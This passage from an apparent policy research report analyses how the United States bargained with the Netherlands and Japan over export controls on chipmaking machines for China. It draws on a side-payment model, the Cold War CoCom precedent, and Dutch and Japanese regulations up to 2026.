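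(10 − *s*) − 6*p* = (*s* − 5) + 6*p*, so *s* = 7.5 − 6*p*

The payment covers the ally's cost only while *p* is below five-twelfths, or about 42%. Each increase of ten percentage points in credibility saves Washington 0.6, so Washington has a reason to raise *p* and the ally has a reason to lower it.

The evidence is mixed on how high *p* is. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to its limits only "under significant duress". The same official called the extraterritorial rules hammers that Washington did not want to use because of the diplomatic damage. If that damage came to more than 6, Washington would do better by backing down, and the ally could call its bluff. European governments did this in the 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline by telling their firms to ignore the American rules.

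### How the payment changes

| Situation | Total payment | Washington ends with | Ally ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ally, no threat | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Threat believed with probability ½ | 4.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Threat certain | 1.5 | 8.5 | −3.5 |
| Two allies needed, signing together | 8.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 each |
| Two allies needed, signing in turn | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 for the first, 3.8 for the last |
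| Two allies, either one enough | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| China raises the ally's cost to 8, no threat | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the ban works only if two allies join and each would lose 2.5, so their total loss is still 5. Three governments now share the gain of 5, so each gets about 1.7 and the total payments to the allies rise to 8.3. The payments rise because a second government can now veto the ban.

Washington does even worse if the two allies sign in turn. Once the first has signed and been paid, the whole 10 depends on the second, which gives up only 2.5 by signing. Washington and the second ally split the remaining 7.5 equally, so that ally collects 6.25. This leaves Washington 3.75 to gain from signing up the first ally, which therefore collects about 3.1, so each ally would rather go last. Washington reached terms with the Netherlands and Japan in the same month, January 2023, which at least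 avoided leaving one of them to hold out alone.

Substitutes can raise or lower the payment. If China could buy equivalent machines from either ally, both must join, and the payment is the higher one just described. If the allies supply different steps and blocking one of them would be enough, Washington can make them compete until the payment falls to 5, which just covers an ally's cost. If the substitute is a Chinese machine, the ban is worth less. If it were worth 6, the payment would be 5.5, and if it were worth less than 5, no deal would be possible. Lind and Mastanduno say that chokepoints work best before the target has had time to adapt, which implies that an ally's bargaining power also declines over time.

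Suppose instead that China threatens more retaliation, which raises the ally's cost from 5 to 8. With no American threat, the payment rises to 9 and each side gains only 1. If the cost exceeds 10, Washington would not willingly pay enough to get the ally to sign. When the American threat is certain, the result depends on how China treats an ally that Washington forced. If China retaliates as hard against that ally as against one that signed, the loss under imposed rules rises from 6 to 9, the payment stays at 1.5, and the ally absorbs the whole increase. If China spares an ally that was visibly forced, that loss stays at 6 and the payment doubles to 3. At a high enough cost, the ally would then rather be forced than sign, and its government might privately welcome an American rule that it denounces in public.

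So far the payment has been money, or something as good. Governments often offer carve-outs instead, which weaken the controls they are meant to secure. Suppose the threat is certain, every sale matters equally, and Washington exempts a fifth of the ally's sales. Washington ends up with 8 and the ally with −4. A cash payment of 1.5 would have given them 8.5 and −3.5, so the carve-out leaves both worse off.

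Exemptions are attractive because BIS can grant them without asking Congress for money. Lind and Mastanduno conclude from the waivers for Korean and Taiwanese factories in China that the Biden administration put coalition solidarity ahead of the embargo's effectiveness. How much a waiver weakens the embargo depends on which sales it allows, and exempting the least dangerous ones gives up much less than a fifth of the benefit.

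### CoCom, 1950 to 1994

The best historical test of this is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used to decide which military and dual-use goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) gives the fullest history of how they came to cooperate. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for the US Congress, is an earlier official account. CoCom had no treaty and no enforcement power, and its delegates in Paris had to decide everything unanimously.

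American aid held the group together at first, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. A US law, the Battle Act, threatened to end aid to countries that shipped restricted goods to the Communist bloc, but Washington never did so. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The embargo list shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958. This fits the worked example's prediction for when an ally gives up more by cooperating and Washington has less to withhold. But the fighting in Korea had stopped in 1953, so a weaker sense of danger explains the shorter list about equally well.

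The allies' later cooperation is harder to explain as a bargain over money. The Office judged that by 1979 growing ties with the East had removed whatever leverage Washington once had. Yet German, French and Japanese officials still wanted CoCom. Some of them valued it for slowing technology transfer, and Tokyo could use the list as an excuse when Moscow or Beijing pressed it to sell something sensitive. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* adds that American leverage rested on allied trust in US security guarantees. Those guarantees were a kind of side payment, but Washington could hardly withdraw them over a single sale of machine tools.

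A CoCom member could ask for an exception when one of its firms wanted to sell a listed item. The committee turned down only 12 of the 1,380 requests it considered in 1974, and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. These low refusal rates are weak evidence of generous terms for the allies, because governments often kept awkward cases away from the committee and the United States itself made about two-fifths of the requests. Lind and Mastanduno write that as Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did too. The Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell machines for precision ball bearings that probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance. A leader that exempts its own exporters avoids the heavy costs that Martin thinks make a commitment credible.

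CoCom's unanimity rule favored members who wanted no change. A single ally could keep a new item off the control list by objecting. Once an item was listed, the United States could block a sale the same way, and it did so in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977. Members could override a refusal by declaring a national interest, but had done so only about 12 times in 30 years.

Chip controls have no comparable default. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each member make its own licensing decisions and includes Russia. If Washington and an ally can't agree on a new restriction, the ally's firms keep selling unless Washington applies its own law to them. CoCom's decisions also bound all its members at once, whereas Washington now negotiates with one government at a time. Chinese firms stockpiled machines between the American announcement and the allied ones.

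The Toshiba-Kongsberg case shows how firms in just two allied countries could undermine a shared export control. In 1987 US intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had advanced, much quieter propellers, which made them harder for NATO to track. Investigators traced the improvement to computer-controlled milling machines that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned firm, had sold in violation of CoCom's rules. The machines had ended up at a Leningrad shipyard.

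Toshiba had turned the Soviet buyers away before, but it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. The French government defended those sales by arguing that the machines were only slightly above the limits, that détente had been in fashion, and that CoCom did not work very well anyway. The case shows how one member's sales can persuade another country's firm that its own restraint is pointless. It is not evidence about side payments, because neither Toshiba nor Kongsberg was bargaining with Washington.

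CoCom had these troubles under easier conditions than today's. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most a tenth of its members' total trade, whereas China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In the worked example, this means the ally's cost is higher, so the payment should be higher too unless Washington has a more credible threat.

### Other reasons for an ally to hold back

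An ally that is slow to cooperate may not be bargaining, and its leaders' public statements are poor evidence of whether it is. At the Bonn summit, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to the end to be reluctant about a stimulus he privately favoured.

An ally may resist controls simply because it sees less danger. Lind and Mastanduno point out that the United States regards China as its main rival, while the Netherlands faces no direct threat from it and South Korea fears being dragged into a war. During the Cold War, European governments also argued that trade with the Soviet Union would improve relations, so they could oppose a ban even when they agreed with the United States about Soviet power. If such disagreement explains an ally's reluctance, new intelligence should move it more than a better offer would, whereas a government that is bargaining should respond to a better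 offer even without new evidence about China.

Japan, which has a territorial dispute with China, put export controls on older immersion lithography machines 14 months before the Netherlands did. Japan may have acted sooner because it saw China as a greater danger, but Nikon also had far less to lose from the rule than ASML did.

The law may also prevent an ally from agreeing. European governments resist export rules that name a particular country, and stopping the maintenance that ASML includes with its machines would breach its contracts. A real legal obstacle should block requests that would burden the ally only slightly as well as those that would burden it heavily, and it should disappear when parliament changes the law. If a government finds the legal powers it needs soon after receiving a good offer, the law was probably an excuse.

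Advanced democracies quickly coordinated controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine, which suggests that they can find legal authority when they want it. That speed doesn't show that they are bargaining over China, because Russia was a nearer danger to Europe.

Commercial lobbying is the hardest explanation to distinguish from bargaining, because in Putnam's theory a powerful lobby at home is one source of a negotiator's strength abroad. The difference should show in which concessions the government accepts. A government bargaining for the whole country might accept tariff relief for another industry, while one mainly protecting a toolmaker would hold out for exemptions covering that firm's best-selling products, and might drop its objections once the firm had delivered its outstanding orders.

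Officials in Paris voiced this kind of suspicion to the Office of Technology Assessment, saying that CoCom members blocked each other's sales until their own firms had a competing product. The Office called its interviews impressionistic, and French officials had reason to deflect criticism because other members said France broke the rules most often.

The best evidence would be what each ally asked for in private and whether it acted after getting it, but governments seldom publish that. Outsiders can usually establish only the order of events, such as whether an ally acted just after a new American threat, a side payment, a change in its own law or the delivery of a large Chinese order.

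## What did the Netherlands concede, delay and refuse?

Every Dutch control on chipmaking machines since 2023 appears in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, with a date and an explanatory note, so the order of events is unusually easy to establish. The bargaining is much harder to trace. Outsiders know what Washington asked for mainly from press reports, and Dutch ministers have refused to tell parliament whether they got anything in return.

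### The EUV licence and the first request for more

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). These machines need an export licence, and the government has allowed none to go to China since. Chinese chipmakers bought ASML's DUV machines instead, so the company kept them as customers. Nothing on the public record suggests that Washington gave the Dutch anything in return for blocking EUV sales.

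On 18 December 2020 the cabinet then adopted three goals for judging exports of chip technology. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, described them two years later in a public letter to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2022). The goals were to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, to avoid unwanted strategic dependence, and to preserve "Dutch technological leadership and Western standards". The last goal is partly commercial, since it could justify withholding a machine to slow a competitor or selling it to pay for ASML's research.

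Washington's next reported request was for a ban on sales of DUV machines, the older type, to China. According to Bloomberg, the US deputy commerce secretary, Don Graves, made the request to Schreinemacher on 1 June 2022. Laurens Dassen, an MP for the pro-European party Volt, asked whether this was true. Schreinemacher (2022), in *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, would not discuss the conversation but said the cabinet took into account that such a request might have economic motives.

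The American rules of October 2022 affected Dutch firms only indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff. In the December letter, Schreinemacher told parliament that the Dutch government was talking to the American government about limiting the rules' unforeseen effects on fair competition. This is the closest thing on record to a Dutch demand before the deal.

### The January 2023 understanding

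The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached their understanding in late January 2023 and published no text. A Dutch newspaper, Het Financieele Dagblad, had already reported an accord on 12 December. In Tweede Kamer (2022), MPs asked what the Netherlands would get for limiting its exports. The minister, Schreinemacher, referred them to her letter of 1 December, which named no benefit.

The terms therefore have to be inferred from what the governments did next. On 8 March 2023 Schreinemacher announced licence requirements in another letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), which mentions talks with "international partners" but doesn't name China, the United States or Japan. The Hague agreed to control the most advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition equipment. If Bloomberg was right about the request of June 2022, this was much less than Washington wanted,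 because ASML could keep selling older immersion machines and servicing the ones it had sold.

The clearest Dutch gain was that Japan put export controls on Nikon's machines too, before the Dutch rule took effect. Schreinemacher had written that the choice of controls took account of the "international level playing field", so Japanese participation was probably a Dutch condition, but no published document confirms this.

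### What the 2023 regulation covered, and when deliveries stopped

Schreinemacher signed the regulation on 23 June 2023. The Staatscourant published it a week later as the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and the licence requirement took effect on 1 September.

The regulation defines the controlled immersion machines by two measurements. The first is the smallest half-pitch, which must be 45 nanometres or less by the usual formula with k₁ set at 0.25. With 193-nanometre light, that requires a numerical aperture of at least 1.07. A lens working in air cannot exceed 1, so this test excludes "dry" machines. The second is overlay precision, which had to be 1.50 nanometres or better. This covered ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors but not the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

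The list also included certain deposition machines and EUV pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off the masks. Officials expected 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year after that. These figures are a poor guide to the number of machines involved, because one licence can cover deliveries to several customers.

In the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), Schreinemacher said that companies would have "the time they need to adapt to the new rules". ASML held a licence to ship the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i until the end of 2023, and Chinese customers had been told not to expect licences for them from 1 January 2024, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint (2024). ASML could therefore keep delivering these models for about eleven months after the understanding. China accounted for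 46% of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2023, as one would expect if buyers were hurrying to beat the deadline.

Washington shortened this period slightly. On 1 January 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of the licence, affecting "a small number of customers in China". DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) cites Bloomberg for the claim that this followed American pressure, and puts the price of the machines at €80 million to €90 million each. The regulation allows the minister to withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy, but neither ASML nor the government has said whether that was the ground. The concession came late, when the licence had little time left to run, and was fairly cheap for ASML, which expected no material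 effect on its 2023 results. The Netherlands is not known to have received anything in return.

### Why the Netherlands can act alone

An EU regulation sets a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses (dual-use goods) that need a licence to leave the EU. New items normally reach the list through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus. In March 2023 Schreinemacher thought consensus was unlikely because Russia could block a Dutch proposal.

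Under Article 9 of the EU regulation, a member state may also ban the export of an unlisted item, or require a licence for it, on grounds of public security or human rights. It must then inform the European Commission and the other member states, and those states can adopt the same control under Article 10. No government had used Article 10 before, and Schreinemacher doubted that many would, since few EU countries make such machines.

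Article 4 of the Dutch Strategic Goods Decree lets the trade minister set these requirements by ministerial order, without a vote in parliament. A Dutch minister who tells Washington that parliament will not accept a control is therefore describing a political limit.

The Dutch government calls its export controls country-neutral because they apply to exports to every country outside the EU. But officials consider the destination, the product and the buyer when they judge each application, so a neutral rule can produce very unequal results, as it did for Chinese customers for the NXT:2050i.

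Dutch ministers defend their licensing power against the EU as well as the United States. In 2022 Dassen suggested that the Netherlands would be in a stronger position if it negotiated through the EU. Schreinemacher replied that export control was a national responsibility and that the Commission had no authority to act. In *Vragen van de leden Hirsch en Thijssen (beiden GroenLinks-PvdA)*, the next trade minister, Klever (2024), wanted closer European coordination but no transfer of national powers. The Netherlands therefore remains free to make its own deals, but it faces American pressure largely alone.

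### Taking licences back from Washington

The American rules of October 2023 required ASML to get a US licence to ship its NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i machines to certain advanced Chinese factories. Dutch export controls did not cover these machines. MPs from three Dutch parties told trade minister Schreinemacher to defend the company more firmly, according to the Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch politicians angered by U.S. move to block ASML exports to China*. The Dutch government could regain the licensing decision by controlling the machines itself.

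In September 2024, the Netherlands extended its export licence requirement to immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*, 2024). According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the company would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to export the two older models. ASML called this a "technical change" and expected no effect on its finances.

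Klever gave security as the reason and told parliament that officials had come to see older machines as relevant to advanced chips. That may well be true, since Chinese factories were making 7-nanometre chips by repeated exposure. But the Netherlands gave up very little by adopting the new rule, because Washington already controlled the most sensitive sales. Whether Washington offered anything beyond the return of licensing decisions is unknown. When Dassen asked whether the Americans had promised anything in return, Klever (2024) answered in *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* that talks with foreign partners were confidential.

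The Netherlands next extended its export controls soon after the American rules of December 2024, which exempted Dutch exports. On 15 January 2025 the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added inspection, deposition and cleaning equipment, as well as software for designing lithography masks. According to Reuters' *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment*, the government described the extension as "very limited" and ASML expected no impact. The timing suggests that the Dutch government was matching American controls to keep its exemption, though no official text links the extension to the exemption.

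In November 2025 the Commission moved the most precise immersion machines and several other items to the common EU list. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) kept the older immersion models on the Dutch list. The Dutch government still decides on each licence, but it can no longer drop the licence requirement for the newer models on its own.

| ASML product | Who must license exports to China | Dutch practice |
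|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | The Netherlands | No machine allowed since the blocked sale of 2019 |
| Immersion machines from the NXT:2000i onwards | The Netherlands since September 2023, under the EU list since November 2025 | Buyers of the NXT:2050i and 2100i told not to expect licences from January 2024 |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | The United States for certain factories from late 2023, the Netherlands since September 2024 | Case by case |
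| Special parts, software and technology for immersion machines | The Netherlands, from the same dates as its controls on the machines | Case by case |
| Upgrades that raise an immersion machine's output by 1% or more | The Netherlands since April 2025 | Case by case |

### Servicing

The US government wants ASML to stop servicing machines in China's advanced factories, as American toolmakers have had to. The Dutch government has accepted licensing but refused a ban. Klever told Dassen that it controls servicing through export controls on specially designed parts, software and technology. ASML has therefore needed a Dutch licence to send specially designed parts for the NXT:2000i since September 2023 and for the NXT:1980i since September 2024.

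In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the government planned to let some of ASML's servicing licences expire. Klever replied that a licence requirement does not mean the government stops granting licences. When two MPs from the centre-right VVD asked how many licences for parts were in force for China and how many would expire that year, Klever (2024), in *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America (beiden VVD)*, declined to give figures. ChinaTalk found that ASML was still doing this servicing in June 2026, so the government has probably kept approving at least some of it.

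The 2025 order tightened the controls by requiring ASML to get a licence for equipment that makes a controlled machine process at least 1% more wafers an hour. For a machine that handles about 250 wafers an hour, that is an extra two or three. The rule makes it harder for a Chinese factory to increase output by improving machines it already has.

The Hague has several reasons to protect the remaining servicing of ASML machines in China. IO+ reports that ASML's service revenue from China is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Beijing adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. Critics of a servicing freeze also warn that Chinese engineers would take the machines apart and learn to maintain or copy them. But continued servicing keeps machines running that new export rules can't recall. Of everything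 the Netherlands has kept out of a ban, servicing is probably what would most limit China's chipmaking if it were banned.

### The Dutch case

The current trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, gave the fullest recent statement of the Dutch position in answers to parliament on 15 June 2026. He wrote that each country is responsible for its own laws and for the export controls its security requires (Sjoerdsma, 2026). The Netherlands shares its partners' concern about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but wants "surgical" measures aimed at military and other unwanted uses, with officials judging each application on its merits. Case-by-case review rules out a country-wide ban. Sjoerdsma opposes the MATCH Act for that reason and because it would extend American law to Dutch exports.

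Sjoerdsma also makes a practical argument. "Export control simply works best when countries cooperate out of conviction," he said in Washington, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). His concern goes beyond sovereignty, because an unwilling government can enforce a foreign rule badly. The Netherlands also has a clear economic interest. ASML is the country's most valuable listed company and earned €27 billion in China over three years, and Sjoerdsma called the matter one of "the core of our economy and our earning capacity".

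The weak point of surgical controls is that officials must know what a factory will make, and a chipmaker can buy an immersion machine for ordinary chips and later use it for advanced ones. ASML (2025) told Dutch television that suppliers cannot judge which Chinese chipmakers should face export controls and that national security is a matter for governments. The Dutch government's decisions also show how hard it is to draw the line narrowly. It left the NXT:1980i out of its controls in 2023 because it considered them unnecessary for that machine, then added it a year later on security grounds.

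Some Dutch critics think the government has already given away too much. Dassen argued in 2024 that withholding ASML's machines would force China to develop its own, and that Europe could then no longer trade access to ASML's machines for technologies in which China leads. IO+ reports complaints that The Hague keeps yielding while Nvidia gets American permission to sell chips to China. These critics see lithography as a bargaining asset, whereas the cabinet argues for narrow security controls.

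### Nexperia and the cost of retaliation

The dispute over Nexperia showed how much damage Beijing could do to Dutch and European industry. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and other products. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister took the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions under a 1952 emergency law, the Goods Availability Act, citing serious governance failures. A day earlier, Washington had extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Wingtech was already on the list.

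In early October an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, and Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's operations in China, where the company packages most of its chips. Carmakers soon warned of shortages, and some cut production. Beijing began allowing shipments again in November, and the Dutch minister then suspended the order.

The episode shows that China can hurt industries far removed from chipmaking machines. But because China was not retaliating against controls on ASML, it does not directly show how much harm another Dutch export control would bring. The two disputes have since become part of the same diplomacy. Sjoerdsma went to Beijing in July 2026 to end disagreements over both Nexperia and ASML, according to NL Times' *Netherlands tried to settle Nexperia, ASML disputes on trade visit to China* (2026).

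The ministers agreed to help the companies settle their dispute through consultation, as Xinhua's *China, Netherlands agree to help firms resolve Nexperia dispute* (2026) reported, but the companies have not settled it. By early September a Chinese court had frozen 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) in assets of Nexperia and the Dutch equipment maker ITEC, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). In November the Amsterdam court barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily management and ordered it to drop certain claims in China. Wingtech plans to contest the ruling, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026).

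### The EUV allegation of June 2026

In June 2026 the dispute with Washington spread to the control on EUV machines, the only one on which the two governments had seemed to agree. Citing a Bloomberg report of 19 June, Gore-Langton (2026) writes in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one.

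The company's defence is persuasive for a complete EUV machine, which weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so ASML would probably notice if one moved. That reasoning does not apply to a second accusation, by anonymous American officials, that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment. ASML denies this too. The officials refused to show Bloomberg any evidence, and nobody has published any since.

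MPs asked whether Washington had shared proof with the Dutch government. In his answers of 10 July, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) would not say, but stated that the authorities had no reason at that point to take enforcement action. He also agreed that unproven allegations and foreign pressure should not steer Dutch controls.

The report appeared four days before Sjoerdsma was in Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act. On the same trip he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, according to Gore-Langton (2026), *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*. The accusation may have been meant to pressure the Dutch, but the timing alone does not prove that, and Washington has raised similar suspicions before.

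### Bargaining, caution or both

The Dutch government's official explanations are weak evidence of its motives. Article 9 allows national controls only for public security or human rights, so even a minister who acted only to please the US government would have had to write much the same explanatory notes.

The EUV policy is better evidence of caution. Several Dutch governments have kept it, although it was a large concession with no visible return. No minister is known to have publicly threatened to reopen EUV sales during the fight over the MATCH Act, as a government that saw ASML's machines mainly as leverage might have done. American pressure could explain part of this restraint, but Dutch officials probably also believe that China should not have the machines.

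Bargaining on ASML's behalf explains the timing better. The 2023 order took effect two months after publication, and licences let deliveries continue until the end of the year. The 2024 order took effect the day after publication, according to its explanatory note to spare the industry considerable disadvantage. The Dutch government used the same legal power slowly when a control would reduce ASML's sales, but quickly when it would bring licensing decisions back from Washington to The Hague. The first order was new and took longer to draft, but that does not explain the licences for the rest of 2023.

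The Dutch received little that resembles a side payment. There is no public sign of money or tariff relief, and the documented benefits are exemptions from Washington's own rules. This is close to the outcome in the worked example when an ally believes the threat, and it fits the former American official's remark about duress.

The Dutch government accepted controls on the most advanced machines out of concern for security, reinforced by American pressure, but ASML's interests shaped how soon the controls took effect and what they left out. In March 2023 Schreinemacher told parliament that security required controlling these machines as soon as possible, yet the government let ASML keep delivering them to China for almost ten more months.

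## What did Japan concede, and how did fear of China shape it?

Japan was party to the same January 2023 understanding as the Netherlands, and its licence requirement took effect on 23 July 2023, 40 days before the Dutch one. Fear of China gave Japan reasons both to impose controls and to limit them. China is a nearby military rival with a territorial claim against Japan, so Tokyo had its own reason to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons. But China also supplies minerals that Japanese factories can't easily replace, so Tokyo had reason to keep the controls narrow and say little about them.

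### Twenty-three kinds of equipment

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published a draft on 31 March 2023 and took public comments until 29 April, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. METI issued the final version on 23 May as a ministerial order, which needs no vote in parliament.

The order added 23 items to Japan's control list. METI's official summary, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), groups them by manufacturing step. A briefing by CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters, describes each one: *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023).

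| Step | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove impurities in a vacuum |
| Deposition | 11 | Machines that lay down cobalt, tungsten or ruthenium |
| Annealing | 1 | Machines that heat a thin film to remove gaps in it |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion machines; coating and developing machines for EUV |
| Etching | 3 | Machines that make very deep, narrow cuts |
| Inspection | 1 | Machines that look for defects in EUV masks |

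Japan's list of machines was longer than the American one in places. BIS created a new category for certain deposition machines in October 2022. CISTEC calculated that one Japanese item covered about 95% of that category, and that Japan's other ten deposition items covered machines outside it.

Restricting some of the items cost Japanese firms very little. Five of the 23 concern only EUV production, such as the protective covers for EUV masks and the machines that make those covers. China had no EUV machines, so Japanese firms had few sales to lose, although the rule does make it harder for China to develop EUV itself.

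The 2023 order also covers coating and developing machines, but only those designed for EUV. Tokyo Electron dominates the market for coating and developing machines, which Chinese factories also need for immersion lithography. By leaving out the immersion versions, Japan probably gave up more influence over China's current production than it gained by controlling the five EUV items.

### A neutral rule with unequal licences

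Neither the order nor METI's summary of it names China. In the summary, METI says the purpose is to prevent military use and that it took account of recent export controls in other countries concerned. According to CISTEC, Yasutoshi Nishimura, the minister at the time, told reporters that the measure covered every destination and that Japan was not following the American rules. The introduction to CSIS's translation, *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, also stresses that the controls apply regardless of destination, although much of the press presented them as aimed at China.

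The press had a point, because the licensing system treats destinations very differently. Exporters to 42 countries and territories can get a bulk licence, which covers many shipments at once. They must have a sound internal compliance system to qualify, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The 42 are Taiwan, Singapore and all members of the Wassenaar Arrangement except Russia and Japan itself.

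Exports to about 160 other countries, including China, need individual licences. Under the circular that accompanied the order, METI's *「輸出貿易管理令の運用について」等の一部改正について* (2023), applications for the most trusted destinations go to regional offices and those for most others go to headquarters. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) said in its headline that the ministry had exports to China in mind.

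The neutral wording let Tokyo deny that it had joined a campaign against China, which gave Beijing less of an excuse to retaliate. The wording also left METI free to decide how strict to be. Nishimura said the rule was not an embargo and that METI could approve a sale if it saw no risk of military use.

US controls are stricter than Japan's. BIS starts from a presumption of denial for the most sensitive sales, while METI judges each case. US rules also cover many unlisted goods when the exporter knows they are going to an advanced Chinese factory, and bar American toolmakers from servicing machines there. Japan's order covers only listed equipment, so a machine that performs just below the listed threshold needs no licence under that order, even if it is going to the same factory. Hamamoto (2026) explains in *Semiconductors and the US-Japan Standoff* that METI can still use a "catch-all"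 power to require a licence for unlisted goods if it suspects military use.

The order left much of Tokyo Electron's trade with China unrestricted. China's share of the company's sales rose from about a quarter in early 2023 to about half in the spring of 2024, when the controls had been in force for most of a year. The rise supports Nishimura's forecast that the controls would have a limited effect on Japanese companies. It does not prove that they failed to stop the most sensitive sales, because Chinese firms were stockpiling and building factories for older chips.

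### Two extensions, and continued servicing

METI has extended the controls at least twice. The first extension took effect on 8 September 2024. According to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024), it added quantum computers, electron microscopes for imaging chips, and the technology needed to design and make gate-all-around transistors, which the most advanced chips use.

METI also revised the limits for seven of the original 23 items, including immersion lithography machines, to secure a "level playing field". The Dutch minister Schreinemacher had used the same phrase in 2023. A revision with that commercial aim can loosen a limit as well as tighten it. METI presumably did not want Nikon to face a stricter rule than ASML.

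The second extension took effect on 28 May 2025 and included more advanced chipmaking tools (METI, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）*, 2025). In early October 2026, Hamamoto checked METI's record of changes and found none from that year aimed at chipmaking equipment (*What Is the MATCH Act?*, 2026).

Servicing is the largest remaining gap between Japanese and American practice. The 2023 order covers both software designed for using the listed machines and the technology needed to design or make them. METI's summary does not mention repair know-how. A Tokyo Electron engineer can therefore probably recalibrate a machine in Shanghai without a licence, though a software update for a listed machine may need one.

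Washington wants Tokyo Electron to stop such work, which ChinaTalk found was still going on in June 2026. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) describes American restrictions as spreading from chips and new machines to maintenance and components.

### What Tokyo got in return

Japan's best-documented benefit is its exemption from American rules. The zero de minimis threshold that BIS introduced in October 2023 did not apply to Japan's immersion machines because Japan already had its own controls on them, so Japan continued to make the licensing decisions.

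The exemption became more valuable in July 2024, when Washington told allies that it might apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule if Tokyo Electron and ASML kept supplying China. Hamamoto writes that Tokyo Electron's shares fell by nearly 7.5%. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Washington would exempt Japan and the Netherlands, and the December 2024 rules exempted both.

BIS explained that the exempt governments belonged to multilateral control regimes and had the authority to control key tools themselves. This explanation links the exemption to Japan's ability to impose controls, but it is weak evidence of a private bargain because BIS exempted 33 countries, many of which have no important toolmaker.

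The evidence for a side payment is much thinner in the case of Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in northern Japan. Rapidus relies on technology from IBM, and the two companies announced their partnership in December 2022, a few weeks before the export control understanding. Washington could have obstructed the partnership and didn't. This may have made Japanese ministers more willing to sign, but the evidence for that is the timing.

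Other facts count against it. Asia News Network's *Japan-U.S. to boost economic cooperation, eying China* shows that Japan and the United States were already planning joint work on advanced chips when Congress passed its $52.7 billion chip subsidy bill in the summer of 2022, before the United States imposed its chip controls that October. Their stated concern was dependence on Taiwan.

The public money for Rapidus is also Japanese. METI selected the company for support under an information-processing law, according to its *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2025). By February 2026, Rapidus had received ¥267.6 billion in investment, ¥100 billion of it from the Japanese government and the rest from 32 companies, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026).

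Rapidus could still make controls easier to accept in Japan. A new chip factory needs etching, coating and deposition machines, so Rapidus could bring orders to Tokyo Electron, unlike tariff relief for cars. Those orders would replace only part of the company's sales to China.

### The warnings about minerals

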